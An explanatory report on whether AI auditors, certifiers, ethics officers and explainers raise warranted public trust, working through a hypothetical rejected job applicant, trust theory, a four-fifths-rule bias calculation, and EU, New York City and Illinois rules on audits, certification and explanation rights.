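# People who audit, certify and explain AI decisions, and whether they raise public trust

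## Trust, accountability and the third party

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, score loans and allocate housing assistance. The people affected can rarely examine these systems, and many could not understand them if they did. Intermediaries are people and organisations that examine an AI system, vouch for it or explain it to those who cannot examine it. They include auditors, firms that sell assurance, certification bodies, AI ethics officers inside companies, and staff who explain decisions to the people affected. Supporters expect this work to raise public trust in AI, but it may not do so, and the AI may not deserve any trust it gains.

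In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a job with a large company, which screens applications with software bought from a vendor. The software scores her below the cut-off, and she gets a rejection by email. She suspects that it marked her down for the two years she spent caring for a parent, but she has no way to find out because the vendor keeps the software's workings confidential. The company's careers page promises a fair process, but testing that promise would require the scores of thousands of other applicants.

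Several people could check the software or explain its decision to her. An auditor could test it on many applications and report whether carers do worse than equally qualified rivals. A certifier could check it against a published standard and let the vendor display a mark. The company's AI ethics officer, an employee who reviews its AI for harm, fairness and compliance, could have objected before the company bought it. Someone in the recruitment office could tell her what lowered her score. All of them would know more than she does, but she cannot check them either, so she would have to trust them too.

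### What trust rests on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management research paper, gives a much-used definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters, and regardless of any power to monitor or control them. Willingness is important because people can go along with someone out of fear, or for lack of an alternative, without trusting them. The applicant may have submitted to the software because every employer in her field uses something like it, so the number of people who use an AI system is a poor measure of how many trust it. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees don't want to bring bad news to a boss when they can predict that he will punish them for it.

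Mayer and colleagues trace trust to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area, so a vendor may write excellent payroll software and know little about fair hiring. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable, which rules out a company whose only principle is profit at any cost. A party can rate high on one of these and low on another. People also differ in how readily they trust others before knowing anything about them.

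An outside auditor can assess some of these grounds for trust better than others. An auditor can test ability fairly directly, by measuring how well the software predicts performance in the job, and can gather some evidence of integrity by comparing what the company says with what it does. Mayer and colleagues say that credible reports from others help shape judgements of integrity. They expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when the trustor has little experience of the other side's goodwill, which is roughly the applicant's position. Benevolence is harder to assess. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) propose audits and several other ways for the public to check on AI developers, but concede that concerns about motives fall mostly outside the paper's scope. Even if an audit showed that the software treats carers like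 everybody else, it could hardly show that the company minds what happens to them.

The 1995 definition covers a party whom the trustor sees as acting with a will of its own, which fits an employer or an auditor better than software. Philosophers draw a similar line between trust and reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives chairs and the weather as examples of things people rely on without trusting them in the full sense. According to one account in that article, trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment. A friend who forgets to bring lunch owes an apology only if they had promised to bring it. By that reasoning, the applicant relies on the software, and trusts or distrusts the vendor, the company and whoever checks them.

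### Trust in the right places

A party is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) applies the word trust to AI models, provided people state what they are trusting the model to do, which the paper calls the contract. A model can meet one contract but not another. For example, the screening software might predict job performance well on average and still be unfair to carers.

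Jacovi and colleagues define trust in a model as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring trust, changing the real quality of the system, and measuring trust again. They treat the size of the change as the warranted part. If someone made the screening software much worse and users trusted it just as much, then something else was causing their trust, perhaps a polished interface. Even a good model can therefore attract unwarranted trust, in which case people avoid harm only by luck.

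They also allow for trust by proxy, where an expert's opinion gives non-experts a reason to trust. For that trust to be warranted, only a system that can keep its contract should be able to pass the expert's evaluation, and the expert has to deserve trust, which is a question about people rather than AI. The same conditions apply to a certification label, which shows the public that a system is certified. If the applicant is reassured by a label that a bad product could have obtained just as easily, her trust is unwarranted even when the product is good.

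The philosopher Onora O'Neill reached a similar view from financial audit in a March 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?* She argued that nobody can obtain trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. An audit can only show whether a party is trustworthy, which gives people a reason to trust it or not, and audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. Her example of misplaced trust was the professionals who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Her example of misplaced distrust was parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the false belief that it was riskier than the disease. In a TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she described the proper goal as "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", rather than simply more trust.

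This makes O'Neill wary of polls. In a 2007 British survey, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. O'Neill observed that such answers record attitudes to a whole profession, while the practical problem is to judge a particular doctor or one of that doctor's claims. The answers also don't show who deserves trust. She called the empirical study of trust largely a distraction from the harder study of trustworthiness.

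That seems too strong for intermediaries. If nobody hears or believes an auditor's accurate verdicts, the applicant is no better off, and researchers can discover this only by studying what people believe. The objection does hold against concluding from a rise in trust that the intermediary did its job.

### Accountability

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in an institution. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), narrows it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, a person or body with standing to judge. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if the forum imposes none, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information.

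Transparency alone falls short of this. If the company published the software's error rates tomorrow, the applicant would know more, but nobody would have the job of questioning the company about them. The body that finds the facts doesn't have to be the one that acts on them. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements, but usually have to leave enforcement to parliament. Similarly, an AI auditor can establish that the software penalises carers, but a regulator, a court, a customer or the company's own board has to act on that finding.

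### Audit, assurance, certification, accreditation

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, distinguishes most of these terms, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. An audit collects relevant information about something and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the thing meets requirements set beforehand. It may find that the thing falls short, whereas certification is a third party's statement that the thing meets the requirements. A vendor's own statement that its product meets them is called a declaration. Accreditation is a statement that a certification body or test laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. An auditor could examine the screening software, a certifier could issue a certificate based on the audit, and an accreditation body could vouch for the certifier.

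A certificate covers only the requirements it is based on. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the pot's cord cannot give anyone confidence in the heating element. Similarly, a certificate that the screening software treats men and women alike would give the applicant no information about how it treats carers.

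Assurance means giving others justified confidence in a claim, whether by audit, testing or review. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish it more sharply from audit. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after launch, to find fault. Assurance also covers how people built and ran the system, continues throughout its life, and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this.

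People also disagree about whether an audit requires formal access to the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) limits assurance audits to work that has this access and produces a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that others can act on. Many researchers and journalists test AI systems without such access and call that auditing too.

### Who counts as a third party

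NIST explains the three parties in terms of a purchase. The first is generally the supplier, the second is generally the purchaser or user, and the third is independent. Whether a checker is a first or second party depends on what is being examined. A company that checks a vendor's software before buying it is a second party, but if the company's whole hiring process is being examined, the same staff doing the same checks are a first party.

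Writers on AI audits often use "second party" and "third party" in different senses. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European law, counts an auditor paid by the developer as a second party and only an organisation with no contract with the developer as a third party. ISO/IEC's definitions depend instead on who controls the auditor and whose interests the auditor represents. The two approaches classify some of the most common arrangements differently.

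| Who checks the vendor's software | ISO/IEC | *Addressing the regulatory gap* |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant whom the vendor hires and controls | First party | Second party |
| An independent certification body that the vendor pays | Third party | Second party |
| A consumer group with no contract | Second party | Third party |
| University researchers with no contract | Third party | Third party |

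A vendor can truthfully advertise a "third-party audit" that a researcher would describe as a paid service. It is clearer to call an assessor a third party if it neither built nor uses the system and does not belong to the organisation it assesses, and to state separately who pays.

The reason to use an outside auditor is that insiders have an interest in the result. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), developers should test their own models but cannot earn trust by vouching for themselves. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. However, *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), which deals with the software that selects what people see on online platforms, describes a trade-off between independence and access, in which internal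 auditors can read a company's documents and data while outsiders may have to rely on what is public.

### Four links

An intermediary can earn warranted trust for a system only if it sees the system and reports what it finds, something changes as a result, and the public learns of the finding and believes it. Avin and colleagues describe nearly all of these conditions. In their account, an auditor gains access to restricted information, then confirms the developer's claims or releases the information in a form that protects secrets. They add that audits contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences.

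In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, cannot produce well-calibrated trust without auditors. Many of the details relevant to safety, they say, are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, and stand to gain if readers accept the argument. It is still plausible, because the applicant would learn little from a copy of the screening software's code.

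Reporting can fail even when auditors have good access. Developers usually give auditors access under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. An auditor may know that the software penalises carers but have no right to say so. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that conflicts of interest can compromise AI audits, as they have compromised audits of companies' environmental and social records.

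Kim and colleagues say that AI audits often fail to bring about change and rarely end in accountability. They cite earlier research that attributes this partly to auditors' habit of testing a model's outputs and ignoring the organisation around it. The requirement for change matters even when an audit finds nothing wrong, because a pass is informative only if a fail would have had consequences for the company. Bovens makes the same point about sanctions.

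Belief depends in part on whether people can use the evidence. O'Neill describes consent forms that satisfy the rules for medical research but that patients cannot understand. The signature protects the doctor, but the patient may trust the doctor less than after a short, honest conversation. She suspects that much of modern accountability similarly produces evidence useful only to overseers. She also notes that polls generally reported falling public trust during the decades when institutions tightened their controls. That is only a correlation, little investigated when she spoke, and real scandals would explain some of the decline.

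Whether people believe an intermediary also depends on the intermediary's own standing. An accreditor can check the certifier, but then someone has to check the accreditor. A lecture on a University of Cambridge website on trust and technology acknowledges that there is no complete answer to the old puzzle of who guards the guardians, because all guarantees are incomplete and at some point people have to trust.

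The applicant's trust is misplaced when her belief in a label is stronger than the other three links justify. Her belief can also be too weak, so that she still assumes the worst though the auditor may have made the software fairer.

No single kind of evidence tests the whole chain. An experiment that shows people a certification label measures belief, and can do so without any audit by using an invented product. Surveys record whom people say they would believe, which is an attitude in O'Neill's sense and may change when they deal with a particular auditor. Published audits give evidence of access and reporting, and sometimes of change, but seldom of whether any applicant heard about them. Outside assessments of AI developers mainly cover what the assessor could see and was free to publish. Interviews can reveal recommendations that managers suppressed, though the interviewees have their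 own work to defend. Even if separate studies found a thorough audit and a rise in trust, they would not establish that the audit caused the rise.

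## What auditors, certifiers, ethics officers and explainers do

The people who might help the rejected applicant start work at different times. The company's AI ethics officer may see the screening software before the company buys it, while an explainer usually starts much later, when somebody questions a particular decision. In a small organisation, the same person may do two or three of these jobs.

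### Auditors

An audit starts with an agreement about what to examine and what to measure it against. When a company uses a vendor's software to score job applications, the company chooses the cut-off, and recruiters may take a second look at applications just below it. An auditor who tests only the vendor's model would miss any unfairness that comes from the cut-off or the recruiters.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites aerospace as an industry that handles audit scope well. Its auditors are external, follow a traceable process under a standard, and test at the level where a fault would appear, so they test the whole aircraft for faults that would appear at that level. As an example of what can go wrong, the paper cites the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Updated control software had gone into service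 without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to deal with the errors it caused.

Next the auditor needs access to past applications and their scores, technical documents, staff to interview, and ideally a way to run new applications through the software. The records may not exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional, and that many organisations lack effective logs. If nobody recorded which version of the software scored which applicant, an auditor can't reconstruct last year's decisions.

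Testing combines reading, interviewing and measurement. According to the careers publisher Vault, AI auditors first learn how a system works by using it and talking to its developers. They then check the data, the results, the security risks and how the organisation governs the system, which takes from a few days to a few months. For the screening software, an auditor could compare how real carers and other applicants fared, and also submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for a two-year gap spent caring for a parent. Real records show what happened to applicants, but carers may differ from the others in ways that matter for the job. The invented pairs isolate the effect of the gap, though they may not resemble the applications the company receives.

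A difference in scores could come from chance, faulty data, a real difference in qualifications or the software itself. The auditor has to weigh the evidence and should let the vendor respond before deciding. A useful report gives the criteria, methods and findings, and lists anything the auditor asked for but did not get.

Follow-up means checking whether the company fixed the problem. The auditors Vault describes work with their employer's technical staff to carry out the recommendations, then monitor the results. That suits an internal auditor, but an outside auditor who designed the repair would later have to judge their own work. It is safer for the company to make the changes and the outside auditor to retest.

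Few of these steps are standard practice yet. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents about AI audits that cover the surrounding system as well as the model, and 65.5% of the documents proposed or discussed an approach instead of applying an existing one. They searched in November 2024, so the review doesn't cover later work. Still, two companies that advertise an "AI audit" may have bought very different services.

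### A bias audit in numbers

Suppose the auditor obtains records for 700 applicants to the company, 400 men and 300 women. The software advanced 120 of the men, a selection rate of 30%, and 63 of the women, a rate of 21%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group:

(63 ÷ 300) ÷ (120 ÷ 400) = 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

Women therefore advanced at 70% of the men's rate. Auditors commonly compare this figure with the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. If the software had advanced nine more women, for a total of 72, their rate would have been 24% and the ratio exactly 0.80.

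The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for spotting procedures that need a closer look, not a definition of illegal discrimination. In US law, an employer can defend a procedure with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and a procedure that passes the four-fifths rule may still be unlawful.

The ratio does not measure validity, which here means whether the scores predict how well people do the job. A lottery would select men and women at nearly equal rates but would be useless for choosing staff. A ratio of 0.70 could come from a test of a skill the job requires, or from a penalty for career breaks that is unrelated to performance. The company could also raise the ratio to 0.80 by rejecting 15 more men, which would not help any women.

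The size of the groups matters too. With 700 applicants, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large would turn up about seven times in a thousand if men and women had equal prospects. But if 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.67, and one more successful woman would bring it to 1.00. Very large groups create the opposite problem. If 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.83 and the software passes, even though chance is a very unlikely explanation for a shortfall of 500 women. An auditor who reports only the ratio leaves out the allowances that the 1978 guidelines make for both situations.

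Some applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose another 100 people left the question about sex blank, and 40 of them advanced. If those 40 were all women and the other 60 were all men, women's overall rate was 116% of men's. If the 40 were men and the 60 were women, it was only 48%. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who drops these 100 people is assuming that they resemble everyone else.

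European auditors also have difficulty checking for racial bias, because data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health and some other sensitive subjects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, allows companies to use such data to find and correct bias when other data would not be enough. They must delete it afterwards and must not let any other party access it. The ban on access could leave outside auditors dependent on the company's own calculations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out that companies may also use the data for systems outside the Act's high-risk category, but are not required to look for bias in them.

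The applicant suspects that the software penalises carers, which this arithmetic doesn't test. More women than men take time off to care for relatives, so such a penalty might explain the 0.70. To find out, the auditor would have to compare carers with other applicants, but most application forms don't include a question about caring.

### Certifiers

A certifier does some of the same work as an auditor but must decide whether to grant a certificate. Certificates vary in what they cover. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how they deal with complaints. A vendor can earn that certificate without anyone having shown that its screening software is fair.

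Certification of a management system normally has two stages. First, the certifier's auditors read the organisation's policies and records and judge whether it is ready. Then they check whether people follow the policies by interviewing staff and tracing selected cases. At the vendor, they might follow one complaint about a score from the customer's email to the engineer who dealt with it. If practice departs seriously from the standard, the vendor has to correct it before it can be certified.

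Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, so that the auditors do not approve their own work. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year and a fuller review before renewal. If the vendor stops meeting the standard or refuses a visit, the certifier can suspend the certificate and then withdraw it. The possibility of withdrawal gives the certificate much of its value, but certifiers earn their fees from the organisations they certify, so they lose a customer each time they withdraw one.

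Under European law, national authorities appoint the certifiers of AI products, which are called notified bodies. Verma and colleagues say these bodies check technical documents and risk management and run their own tests, including for hiring systems. But according to the 2026 amendment, biometric systems such as face recognition are the only sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act that can currently need a notified body. Annex III also covers hiring, credit and education. Vendors of hiring software assess their own products and sign a declaration.

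### AI ethics officers

The AI ethics officer works inside the organisation and does most of the job before a system goes into use. The first step is screening, in which teams that want to build or buy an AI system fill in a form about what it does, whose data it uses and whom it affects. A tool that predicts how much printer paper to order passes in minutes, but software that ranks job applicants goes on to a full review because its mistakes could keep people from getting work.

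The full review produces an impact assessment, which sets out the system's purpose, the people it could harm and how, the evidence on each harm, and who will do what about it. The officer might ask the vendor how the screening software treats gaps in employment, and ask recruiters how a rejected applicant could get a person to review the decision. The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires product teams to complete such an assessment early in development. Teams must also report certain uses to a central office, including those that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities.

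The officer then advises whether to release the software, release it with conditions, wait, or not release it at all. Suppose the vendor has never tested the effect of employment gaps. The officer recommends waiting, but the head of recruitment wants the software running before the busy season. If they can't agree, the officer takes the matter to a committee or a senior executive.

What happens when an ethics officer objects depends on who can overrule whom. In some companies the officer only advises, and the head of recruitment can go ahead even with a written objection on file. In others a committee must approve high-risk uses, and only the chief executive or the board can reverse its decision. The job title is the same in both cases, so to judge what the officer's approval is worth, an outsider needs to know who can overrule it and whether the reasons must be put in writing.

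The EU's AI Act does not require companies to appoint an "AI Officer" or adopt any particular form of internal governance, according to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It does require those that supply high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of management and staff. Data protection officers have a much stronger position, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids employers to dismiss or penalise them for doing their job and requires them to report to the highest level of management. An AI ethics officer gets that protection only if they are also the data protection officer.

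### Explainers

Few people have "explainer" as a job title. Recruiters, loan officers, benefits caseworkers, complaints staff and data protection teams explain AI decisions, often as a small part of their jobs.

When the applicant asks why the company rejected her, someone has to find the record of her case and check whether the software rejected her automatically or a recruiter read her application and agreed with the score. The explainer then works out which facts about her counted most and what would have changed the result. Suppose she scored 61 against a cut-off of 65, and the two-year gap lowered her score by eight points. A good reply would tell her that she would have passed without the gap and explain how to correct a mistake or ask a person to reconsider.

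Many machine-learning models don't add up points in this way. For those models, the explainer uses a second program to estimate how much each fact contributed, and different estimation methods can give different answers. The explainer also has to choose what to mention. The applicant might also have passed with one more professional certificate. A reply that mentioned the certificate but left out the gap would be accurate but would hide her best ground for complaint.

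The company may not have the information. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unsigned guide for businesses, sensibly advises companies to secure the vendor's help by contract before the first request arrives, and to keep records that let them reconstruct individual decisions.

The explanation shows the applicant why she lost points, but one case can't show whether the software treats carers worse as a group. An audit could show that without explaining the decision on her own application.

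### Legal rights to an explanation

People in the EU can demand some of this work. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. When such a decision is allowed, the person can usually ask for a human to step in and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

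Lawyers argued for years over whether that phrase amounts to a right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still read the GDPR as granting information about automated processes but no substantive right to a detailed explanation. The EU's highest court took a more generous view in February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then failed to explain the assessment properly. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person the extent to which different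 data would have changed the result.

The court also dealt with trade secrets, the usual reason for refusing access. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The vendor in the applicant's case therefore couldn't refuse access just by calling its software confidential. National law also can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

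The GDPR right has a large gap, however. It covers only automated decisions, so a company can argue that it doesn't apply because a recruiter made the final choice. An earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, narrowed this gap by treating a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender relies on it heavily. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the Austrian ruling as building on the SCHUFA ruling. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by covering decisions that a company takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision.

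| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Decisions with such effects that rest on the output of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure |
| Who can ask | The person whose data the system used | A person who considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights |
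| Who must explain | The data controller, which decides why and how to use the data | The deployer, which uses the AI system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles applied, and which data they used and how | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation, according to the AI Act Service Desk's text of the article. AlgoSoc concludes that the article matters only when the GDPR gives a person no such right. In practice, this makes it most useful when a human took a real part in the decision.

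It is unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86, because the AI Act's wording supports two readings. Most of the Act, including Article 86, began to apply on 2 August 2026. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so nobody can use the right. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists hiring software, and that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 could have included it among the postponed rules.

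Even if the applicant is right, she may struggle to use Article 86 before December 2027. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them, but this duty, which Stanciu (2025) describes as proactive, has been postponed. So have the rules that require vendors to keep logs and give deployers usable information. Until these rules apply, she might have a right to an explanation without the AI Act obliging anyone to tell her that software was involved.

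People often need an explanation of an AI decision before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium.

### Pay and numbers

There is better information on pay than on how many people do this work. The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025), from an international association of privacy and AI governance professionals, puts the average base salary of legal and compliance staff in AI governance at $190,000. The survey, conducted in March and April 2025, drew more than 1,600 respondents in over 60 countries from the association's own community. Pay varies widely by region, with base salaries of $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe. The average is also a poor guide to what a technical auditor earns, let alone a caseworker who explains benefit decisions.

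The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found that 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance, as were over 85% of those that used AI. Almost half of respondents called it one of their top five strategic priorities, according to the IAPP summary. These shares of survey respondents can't be converted into a number of jobs, because a company "working on AI governance" could have a department of fifty or one lawyer who spends a few hours a week on it.

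The people who do this work would be hard to count because they are spread across privacy, legal, security, ethics, audit and other departments, and much of the work goes by other names. In *Book: Auditing AI* (2026), J. Nathan Matias recalls a first assignment at the predictive-text company SwiftKey sixteen years earlier that could be an AI auditor's job description today: finding out whether each new version was better than the last and detecting harmful failures.

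In June 2025 the journalist Robert Capps published a list in *The New York Times Magazine* of 22 jobs that AI might create, grouped under trust, integration and taste. FlexOS's *What Comes After the Replacement Talk?* (2025) summarises the trust group, which includes AI auditors, "AI translators" who explain what systems do, and "trust authenticators". Capps drew on interviews with economists and other specialists, so the list is informed opinion about which jobs may appear. It doesn't show how many people hold them now.

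One of the people interviewed, the management scholar Ethan Mollick, expects companies to employ "sin eaters", who take final responsibility for what an AI system produces. This differs from what auditors and explainers do. An employee can accept the blame for the screening software's decisions without having tested it, and the applicant would then know whom to hold responsible but not whether the software was fair.

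## How the roles became official: laws, standards, licences and voluntary pledges

In most countries, anyone can go into business as an AI auditor. Since 2021, legislators and standards bodies have begun to make the role official. Some measures require companies to hire an auditor or pass a check before they sell a product, and others set rules for the auditors themselves. In September 2026, six companies voluntarily promised the US president to bring in outside auditors. Nearly all of these measures call for someone "independent", but they differ on who appoints the intermediary, who pays, what it may see, what the public gets to read, and what happens after a bad finding.

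### Audits required by law

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to the rejected applicant's case. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

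Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person. The applicant's would-be employer could decide for itself that its recruiters give other things more weight, and so never commission an audit. Even if it did commission one, the auditor would not have to check how the tool treats carers.

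Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the companies meet their duties under the act, which include assessing and reducing the risks from the algorithms that choose what people see.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, applies to frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first of the three to require a yearly outside audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*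 (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty starts a year later, in 2028.

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The employer or the software vendor | The platform | The developer |
| Who pays | In practice, the employer or vendor | The platform | The developer |
| What the auditor may see | Whatever data the employer or vendor supplies | All relevant data and premises, with answers to questions | All materials reasonably necessary, though the developer may forbid notes and copies |
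| What the public can read | A summary with selection rates and impact ratios | The report, minus confidential parts, within three months | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |
| What follows a bad finding | Nothing under this law | A written response within a month, and a possible fine for the underlying breach | Recommendations, and a possible penalty for the underlying breach |

In all three places, the company under examination chooses its own auditor. The laws include conflict-of-interest rules to offset this. New York disqualifies anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a material financial interest in either. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any in the following 12. The platform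 must also change its auditor after ten years.

Illinois has a shorter rule. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract with the developer would count.

The Illinois auditor also works from criteria that the developer largely writes. The Act requires each developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects the model from theft and responds to incidents, but leaves most of the content to the developer. A clean audit report will mean that the developer published what it had to and kept its own promises, which could be demanding or weak. The promises concern only catastrophic risk, not harms such as unfair hiring. The Act defines catastrophic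 risk as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Regulators in Europe will also see more than regulators in Illinois. A platform may cut confidential material from the public version of its audit report, but must send the complete report to the European Commission and the national regulator. The Illinois developer sends the state a redacted copy, and if the Attorney General asks to see the report, the Act again provides for access "with redactions". The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the confidential content.

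None of the three laws punishes a company for a bad finding. An employer in New York that posts an impact ratio of 0.40 and keeps using the software has complied with Local Law 144, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a discrimination case under other laws. The city can fine employers that skip the audit, the summary or the notice up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

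A platform that gets anything other than a fully positive audit opinion under the Digital Services Act must explain within a month how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. If the Commission then finds a breach, it can fine the platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Illinois does not require developers to follow or answer recommendations. However, its Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, and an audit report could supply the evidence. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of revenue, compared with 6%, or $30 million, under the European law.

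If the federal government adopts audit requirements at least as strict as those in SB 315, Illinois can designate them, and a developer that meets them will count as meeting the state's. A voluntary pledge to hire an auditor would not be enough, because the federal measure has to require the audit.

### Product checks and management certificates

The EU's AI Act works more like the law on lifts or medical devices, which requires the maker to show that a product meets the requirements before selling it. The Act calls this a conformity assessment, and vendors of hiring software carry it out themselves.

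Biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can need a notified body, and even for them the outside check is often optional. A vendor that fully applies the EU's approved technical standards may assess its own system. It must go to a notified body if it departs from those standards or if they do not exist yet, so vendors will need notified bodies less as more standards are completed. If the law already requires outside approval for a product that contains AI, such as a medical device, the body that approves the product also checks the AI.

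These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The 2026 amendment, which grew out of the Commission's "digital omnibus" package of simplifications, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then stays outside the high-risk rules until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have a separate deadline. The vendor in the applicant's case could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and would not need a conformity assessment as long as it did not significantly change the design.

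No law requires organisations to follow ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI. They seek the certificate because customers ask for it or because it looks good. In July 2025 the same standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems by setting out what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. The general rules bar certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems, so a certifier can't help a client write policies and then certify them.

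| | Notified body under the EU AI Act | Certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The vendor, from bodies that a national authority has approved | The organisation, from any certifier on the market |
| Who pays | The vendor | The organisation |
| What it may see | Technical documents, training and test data, and the model itself if nothing else settles the question | Policies, records, staff and sample cases, within a scope that the organisation proposes |
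| What the public can read | A mark on the product and an entry in an EU database for most Annex III systems, but no assessment report | On request, whether the certificate is valid and what it covers |
| What follows a bad finding | No certificate, so no lawful sale | No certificate, but the organisation can go on selling |

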